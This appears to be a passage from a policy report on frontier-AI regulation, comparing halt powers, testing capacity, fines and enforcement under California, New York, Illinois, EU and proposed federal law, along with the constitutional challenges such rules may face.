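A fixed wait requires no proof of danger, so the developer can't avoid it by disputing the evidence. But Developer A could leave the model untouched for 75 days and learn nothing about it, so the wait makes most sense if outside evaluators have access throughout, as Amodei also proposes. Legislators would still have to define "much stronger", and a developer might avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements.

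### What a 30-day halt costs Developer A

Halting a model has a price, so the authority needs some idea of when it is worth paying. At $10 million a day, a halt that delays release by 30 days costs Developer A $300 million. The halt pays for itself if the expected harm it prevents is greater than that:

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the halt

The halt has to cut the chance of a $1 billion harm by more than 30 percentage points, or that of a $100 billion harm by more than 0.3 points. The table gives the minimum cut for halts of other lengths, including the 45 and 135 days possible under the July FRONTIER Act.

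| Length of halt | Cost to Developer A | $1 billion harm | $10 billion harm | $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 days** | $70 million | 7 points | 0.7 points | 0.07 points |
| **30 days** | $300 million | 30 points | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| **45 days** | $450 million | 45 points | 4.5 points | 0.45 points |
| **135 days** | $1.35 billion | Never worthwhile | 13.5 points | 1.35 points |

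These figures suggest that a long halt makes sense only for very large harms, while a week's halt to check something specific is often cheap. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore matters, because a harm just above the bill's $1 billion minimum would rarely justify even a 30-day halt on financial grounds.

The calculation measures damage in dollars, which doesn't fully capture a harm that kills thousands of people. It also counts all the revenue the company loses as the cost of delay, although some of that revenue would have been taken from a rival or would still arrive a month later. The loss to users, however, could be larger than the revenue. If the model could find and fix security flaws in hospitals' computers, a month's delay would leave those hospitals exposed, and the fees Developer A would have charged them wouldn't measure the damage.

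The halt itself also has to reduce the risk. If Developer A's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and nobody changes anything during a 30-day halt, the chance is still 2% afterwards, and the halt has only delayed the risk. The delay may have some value if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses in their systems, but it is worth much less than a repaired model. An order should therefore list what the developer must do, as the July FRONTIER Act requires where a remedy exists.

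By the same arithmetic, a court that required proof that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would refuse some halts that were worth making. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, so its expected harm is $1 billion, and a 30-day halt is long enough to make it safe. The authority isn't sure whether Developer A's model is dangerous. A halt that costs $300 million is worth making if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 30%. If dangerous models had a 10% chance of causing the disaster, that threshold would fall to 3%.

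This is a reason not to hold every order to the same high standard of evidence, though it doesn't justify stopping every model that worries officials, because their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A weak suspicion could justify a week's halt or a ban on internet access, and the authority could need better evidence for longer orders. The July FRONTIER Act partly works this way, since a preliminary judgment supports a 45-day order and a full finding supports 90 more days.

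### Whether the government has enough testers

All of these powers depend on officials who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In June, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) proposed raising CAISI's appropriation from its current $15 million to $100 million a year. The current appropriation equals a day and a half of the revenue that Developer A expects from its new model. If CAISI spent nothing on computers, it could employ 30 experts at $500,000 each with $15 million, or 200 with $100 million. The proposal would also let CAISI pay experts more than the normal civil service scale, which may matter as much as the size of the budget, given what the developers pay.

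The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose, for example, that eight developers each submit a new model every 60 days, or about 49 a year. If CAISI has three teams of testers and each team needs 30 days per model, it can review about 36 of them. If the law requires approval, the other 13 join a queue that gets longer every year. Under default permission, those 13 models, more than a quarter of the total, go ahead without a review.

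In both cases, the office would do better to sort submissions by risk than to review them in the order they arrive. A minor update might get two days, while a model that had just learned to hack well-defended systems might get 60. Under default permission, the authority could also be allowed to extend the 30 days once, for a stated reason, so that a temporary staff shortage didn't force it to choose between a bad approval and an unjustified hold.

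Private testers could add capacity, and both the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on them. ARI says there is no independent private market for this work yet, so the government would have to do it at first. The Institute for Security and Technology says that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. Government assessment seems right for the decision to stop a model, because a private tester who triggers a $300 million halt will come under great pressure from the company paying them.

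The shortage of testers is a strong argument against requiring approval for every training run, internal use and release from the first day of a new law. It is a weaker argument against an emergency power, which officials might use only once or twice a year and for which they could borrow experts from other agencies. The argument is also partly circular, because Congress has little reason to pay for testers while nobody has to act on their findings.

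### Guarding against political abuse

An official who can stop a model can also use that power to punish a company that criticized the president, or to help a competitor that donated to the president's party. Hashim, who thinks a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted Anthropic, thinks this fear shaped the company's draft. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, says Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Threatening to stop a model might be enough to pressure a company. At $10 million a day, a 45-day order would cost Developer A $450 million, so it would make large concessions to avoid one.

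As safeguards, the July FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to give reasons in writing, send Congress a copy of every order within three days, and end an order once the developer has met the conditions for lifting it. The secretary also can't repeat a provisional order on the same facts. The bill makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Informal action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

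That last rule would limit the kind of pressure the government used in 2026, but officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The earlier protections also have gaps. The secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not hear about a 45-day halt until it was over. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except for constitutional claims. If the secretary let the order lapse on day 45, Developer A would have lost $450 million and might never have a judge review the reasons.

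Anthropic's draft goes too far the other way by making the government wait for a judge even when a model is already breaking into other people's computers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* suggests something in between, an emergency power "subject to prompt judicial review". If "prompt" meant that the secretary could act alone for ten days and then needed a court's approval, an unjustified order would cost Developer A $100 million, less than a quarter of what it could lose under the July bill.

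An official can also abuse this power by not using it. A secretary who serves a president opposed to "putting on brakes" might ignore a real danger at a favored company, and a court can rarely force an official to use an emergency power. Approval requirements and default permission reduce this problem because officials have to review every company's model and leave a record. A developer whose rival was cleared in three days could at least ask why its own review took 30.

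### Which power suits which decision

A law can combine the three designs, as drug law does by using them at different stages. For AI, the choice of design could depend on how much officials know at each stage and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

An authority asked to approve a training run before it starts would mostly be guessing, so the power to stop a run fits this stage better. Halting a run wastes little of the training already done, because developers save snapshots and can resume from the latest one. If each of Developer A's 100,000 chips costs $2 an hour, leaving them all idle costs $4.8 million a day, but the company could usually use them for other work.

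Default permission suits internal deployment because the model already exists, testers can examine it, and a developer that files early can overlap much of the 30-day review with the end of training. If the review overlapped with the last 20 days of post-training, Developer A would wait only ten days longer, at a cost of $100 million. The snapshot it files on day 1 may differ from the model its engineers get on day 30, so the company would have to report any changes.

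Approval in advance makes most sense where the decision is irreversible, and the clearest case is publishing a model's weights.

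## Enforcing the duty and defending it in court

No court can undo the publication of a model's weights, so the law has to deter developers from publishing them unlawfully. How well it does so depends on the size of the penalty and how likely developers think they are to pay it.

### When a fine is large enough

Suppose Developer A's safety framework promises a set of tests that would take 30 days. A skips them and releases its model 30 days early, which brings in an extra $300 million. If A cares only about money, a penalty deters it only if:

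chance of paying the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

The table applies this to penalties in current laws and one bill, using the maximum fine for a single violation that lasts 30 days.

| Penalty | Where it applies | What A would pay | Chance of paying that would deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 million per violation** | California; first violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
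| **$3 million per violation** | Later violations in New York and Illinois | $3 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| **$1 million per violation per day** | July FRONTIER Act | $30 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| **3% of worldwide turnover** | EU AI Act | $600 million | More than 50% |

The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois figures from the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A $10 million fine would still have cost A only one day of the revenue it expects from the model.

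SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the attorney general might try to multiply the fine by arguing that each skipped test was a separate violation. A would have to pay the maximum fine for 300 violations before the total matched its gain. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty, ten violations would be enough.

The EU's fine is the only one in the table that could deter A for a single violation, but 3% of revenue is the maximum. If the European Commission usually fined companies 1%, A would pay $200 million and still profit from the violation. A is also less likely to be fined than to be noticed. If the Commission has a 50% chance of spotting the breach, a 60% chance of opening a case and a 70% chance of winning it, A has a 21% chance of being fined. To deter A, the fine would then have to exceed $1.4 billion, or about 7% of its revenue.

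Staffing affects the first two of those chances. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

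Fines based on turnover also have little effect on a laboratory that has investors but no sales. The EU partly addresses this by setting the maximum at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but €15 million is a small sum for a company that can afford a frontier training run. A better design would tie the maximum to the gain from the breach. US criminal law already lets courts fine an offender twice the gain, and the same rule here would deter any company that thought it had more than a 50% chance of being fined that amount.

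Most companies consider more than the fine when deciding whether to obey a law. Their lawyers and employees dislike breaking it, and a public case can frighten customers. A $1 million fine may therefore be enough to make a company publish a document on time, but it is much less likely to make one give up $300 million.

### Who can bring a case

| Law | Who can enforce it? | Can victims sue under it? | When does enforcement begin? |
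|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | The state attorney general | It doesn't say; employees can sue over retaliation | January 1, 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | The state attorney general; the financial regulator for missing or false registrations | No | January 1, 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | The state attorney general | No | January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | The European Commission, through its AI Office | No, but they can complain to the AI Office | August 2, 2026 |
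| **FRONTIER Act, July text** | The US attorney general, and for most duties any state attorney general who opts in | The penalties are for attorneys general to pursue | Not enacted |

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's law has no such clause but lets only the attorney general seek the civil penalty. Giving one official control keeps enforcement consistent and protects companies from hundreds of weak claims. But the law goes unenforced if that official is busy, short of experts or reluctant to sue a large local employer. The FRONTIER Act's opt-in rule is an improvement because one reluctant attorney general couldn't block a case.

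The California and New York laws both forbid every frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but their main penalty clauses mention only large developers. Neither state seems to have discussed this gap much. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) shows the same wording in California's code. Developer B, with $300 million in revenue, could therefore lie about its model's dangers without facing a fine under SB 53. The attorney general could still sue B under California's general business law for misleading the public, but the usual penalty there is at most $2,500 per violation.

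### Sanctions other than fines for breach

A company that hides a problem may face greater liability than the problem itself would have caused. SB 53 caps the penalty for a false safety statement at $1 million, but lying to a federal agency is a crime, and a listed company that misleads investors about a serious danger can owe them damages based on their losses. Anthropic has filed to go public, and *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that OpenAI has too. For these companies, securities law may soon punish a misleading safety report far more heavily than the AI statutes do. But securities law protects investors, so it works only if the false statement affects the share price.

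Executives might also respond more to personal penalties. Under US accounting law, chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report can lead to up to ten years in prison. An AI law could require the chief executive to sign the quarterly summary of internal risk on similar terms. But if the penalty depends on knowledge, executives may prefer not to know. US food law avoids this problem by holding managers responsible for violations they had the power to prevent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although his fine was only $250. A similar rule for AI that carried prison sentences could drive careful people out of the jobs where they are needed.

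The July FRONTIER Act reserves criminal liability for people who willfully violate an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. It also sets a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day for these cases. If Developer A ignored an order for 30 days, the fine could reach $300 million, which would only equal its gain, so most of the deterrence would come from the threat of prison.

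Withdrawing permission to operate is even more powerful. New York's registration duty comes close to a licensing system, but the act gives the regulator no express power to refuse or cancel a registration. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $70,000 for A's 70-day internal deployment. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict a model's access to the market and can fine a company just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If a quarter of A's expected revenue came from the EU, a 120-day ban would cost it $300 million, but a ban would cost nothing to a developer that kept its model in California for its own use.

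Damages after an accident add a further threat, if victims know what happened and the company can pay.

### What enforcers have done so far

By early December, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was setting up an AI accountability program. His office was then investigating xAI over sexualized images, a matter SB 53 does not cover.

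Bonta opened a formal investigation into the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in August. California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. Pho had already reported that SB 53 didn't cover the hack, though it had looked like an obvious first case. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) states more cautiously that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the threshold for reporting.

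The investigation therefore probably relies on other laws. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a POLITICO report, mentions consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, along with the security commitments OpenAI made when it restructured. Those commitments could be more useful than the statute because they bind OpenAI specifically and Bonta negotiated them himself.

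Bonta is now asking for stronger tools. He is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. AB 1 would require incidents like the summer's to be reported within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

New York's law isn't in force yet, but the state's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena in June on behalf of 42 states. Other states also acted without a frontier AI law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a demand by 15 states for answers about the Hugging Face break-in, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with its own subpoena on August 24. A subpoena can uncover facts that a narrow reporting duty missed, but in this case the states sent theirs after OpenAI had publicly disclosed what happened.

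The EU AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. It can request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. No fine had become public by early December, which is unsurprising after four months.

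Critics wanted a faster response. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). His complaint is partly about detection, since an authority that learns of breaches from companies' own announcements will mostly catch the companies that disclose them.

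### The Federal Trade Commission and the suit to stop development

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without an AI-specific law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

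The FTC could prove deception more easily than unfairness. If a company told customers that it tested every model in isolation and it didn't, the agency could treat the claim as deceptive. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force, but it also gives companies another reason to promise less. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Courts have let the agency use this test against companies with poor cybersecurity. The test fits a model that leaks customers' data much better than one that might help design a dangerous successor.

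The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating a 2012 order. But seven years is a very long time in AI development. An order could do more good if it required outside assessments of internal deployment from the start.

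Private groups have asked for much more. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

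The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. California law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an association can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the challenged practice. The remedy is a bigger obstacle, because a judge would have to decide how far an entire industry may go, and California courts can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The leaders' warnings show that they considered the danger real, but not that developing the models was unlawful.

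A narrower suit would have better prospects. California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes, so a nonprofit might ask a court to order a developer to follow its published framework. The company would reply that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. The statute expressly reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general, so the nonprofit could argue that others may seek a court order, but courts haven't settled the question.

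### Compelled speech

Developers can also challenge the law itself. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under a test from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They are much stricter when a rule requires a company to give an opinion.

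Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show how a reporting duty can fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court sided with X against a law that made social media platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled that California probably couldn't make online services assess whether their designs exposed children to harmful material. Services had to give those assessments to the state on request, but the assessments weren't public, so keeping reports confidential isn't enough to protect a reporting duty.

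A requirement to report training compute, test results or a break-in looks fairly safe from legal challenge, because these are facts about the company's own operations. SB 53's framework duty is somewhat more exposed because it makes a developer explain how it thinks about risk. Its defense is helped by the fact that the risks are deaths and property damage, and that the developer chooses its own approach. A duty to assess "harmful manipulation", which ARI's federal blueprint includes, is closer to the reports the appeals court rejected. Legislators could make that duty easier to defend by defining manipulation through conduct, such as fraud, and excluding political opinions.

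A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could argue that requiring approval before release is censorship, since courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases. The government would answer that it is regulating what the model does. A similar argument succeeded in 2001, when a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs.

If weights do count as speech, the procedure for blocking their publication matters. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The July FRONTIER Act's provisional orders can last 45 days before most challenges can reach a court, so an order stopping a publication would be legally vulnerable. Halting internal use or a training run is easier to defend in court, because the company isn't trying to communicate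 anything to the public.

### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. An examiner who can open any file at a developer at any time is conducting something like a continuous search, so the government needs a warrant, consent or an exception to the warrant requirement.

The best-known exception covers closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions:

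1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute tells owners what to expect and limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Frontier AI could probably meet the first condition. The second is plausible because a developer can delete logs or change a model overnight. But the Court made the exception harder to use in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had put only four industries in that group: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

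The Court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a clear and significant risk to the public. A government lawyer could argue much more convincingly that a model that can break into well-defended computers poses such a risk. But developers have operated for years with little specific regulation, and a court may hesitate to add a fifth industry to the list based on a new statute.

A law that gives government evaluators unlimited access and imposes immediate fines for refusal is therefore the most vulnerable to legal challenge. The SAFE AI Act and California's AB 1 could both be vulnerable in this way, depending on their final wording. Illinois's annual audit is safer because the developer hires a private auditor for a defined task. The FRONTIER Act's verification organizations carry an intermediate risk because, although they are private, a court might treat them as government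 agents if they must report to officials.

Legislators could give a developer a few days to challenge a demand, and order it to preserve the disputed records until the challenge is decided. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court suggested something similar for hotels, where police could guard the register until a hearing. A five-day challenge would take up 7% of Developer A's 70-day internal deployment, which is tolerable for a request about old logs but much too slow during a break-in. In emergencies, officials could rely on the existing exception for urgent threats. Congress could also make inspection a condition of a license, as it does for nuclear plants, but that would require a licensing system.

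### Trade secrets

The industry group NetChoice complained in June that the audits and data sharing in an earlier federal draft could put companies' trade secrets at risk, as Roll Call reported. This objection can also be made on constitutional grounds, since a trade secret can be property and the government must pay for property it takes.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide case. The Supreme Court held that the government could be taking a company's property if it disclosed test data it had promised to keep secret. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted when the law already allowed officials to disclose it. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled on similar grounds against Massachusetts, which wanted tobacco companies to reveal each brand's ingredients so that it could publish them.

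A law that forced developers to publish their training methods would be the most exposed to a takings claim. Confidential filings are much safer, especially if the law tells companies before they file who may read the filings and when officials may share them. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from public documents if they describe the redaction where possible and keep the full version for five years. A regulator can then check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or just an embarrassing result. A developer that proved a taking would usually receive compensation rather than an order blocking the law, though compensation for a leading company's training method could be enormous.

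### Federal override of state laws

State laws face the added risk that Congress could override them, and President Trump has tried to do some of this without Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The Federal Communications Commission also asked whether it could use its powers to override state AI rules. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

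A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The administration needs a federal statute that conflicts with the state law, or an argument that the state is unconstitutionally interfering with interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. A state rule that applied to training done entirely elsewhere, by a company with no business in the state, would still be vulnerable. New York reduces this risk by covering only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

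By its own terms, SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer with secret government work might try to use the contract exception to withhold a report, so the meaning of "strictly conflicts" could become important.

A statute passed by Congress would block state AI laws far more effectively than either of the administration's efforts. The July FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still enforce rules about how people use AI, as well as generally applicable laws, for example by prosecuting fraud or suing over a break-in. The act would probably block AB 1's embedded evaluators, because they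 are a form of outside auditing specific to frontier developers.

The trade could still help enforcement. State attorneys general who opted in could seek a penalty of up to $1 million a day instead of a single $1 million fine, and the federal law would apply wherever a developer worked. But states would lose the power to go further than the federal law. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the sponsors' earlier draft turned the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling".

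Timing could also create a gap, because the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its most important rules. If state duties ended when the bill became law, Developer A could complete two 70-day internal deployments before the federal requirements were ready. Congress could prevent this by leaving each state duty in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect.
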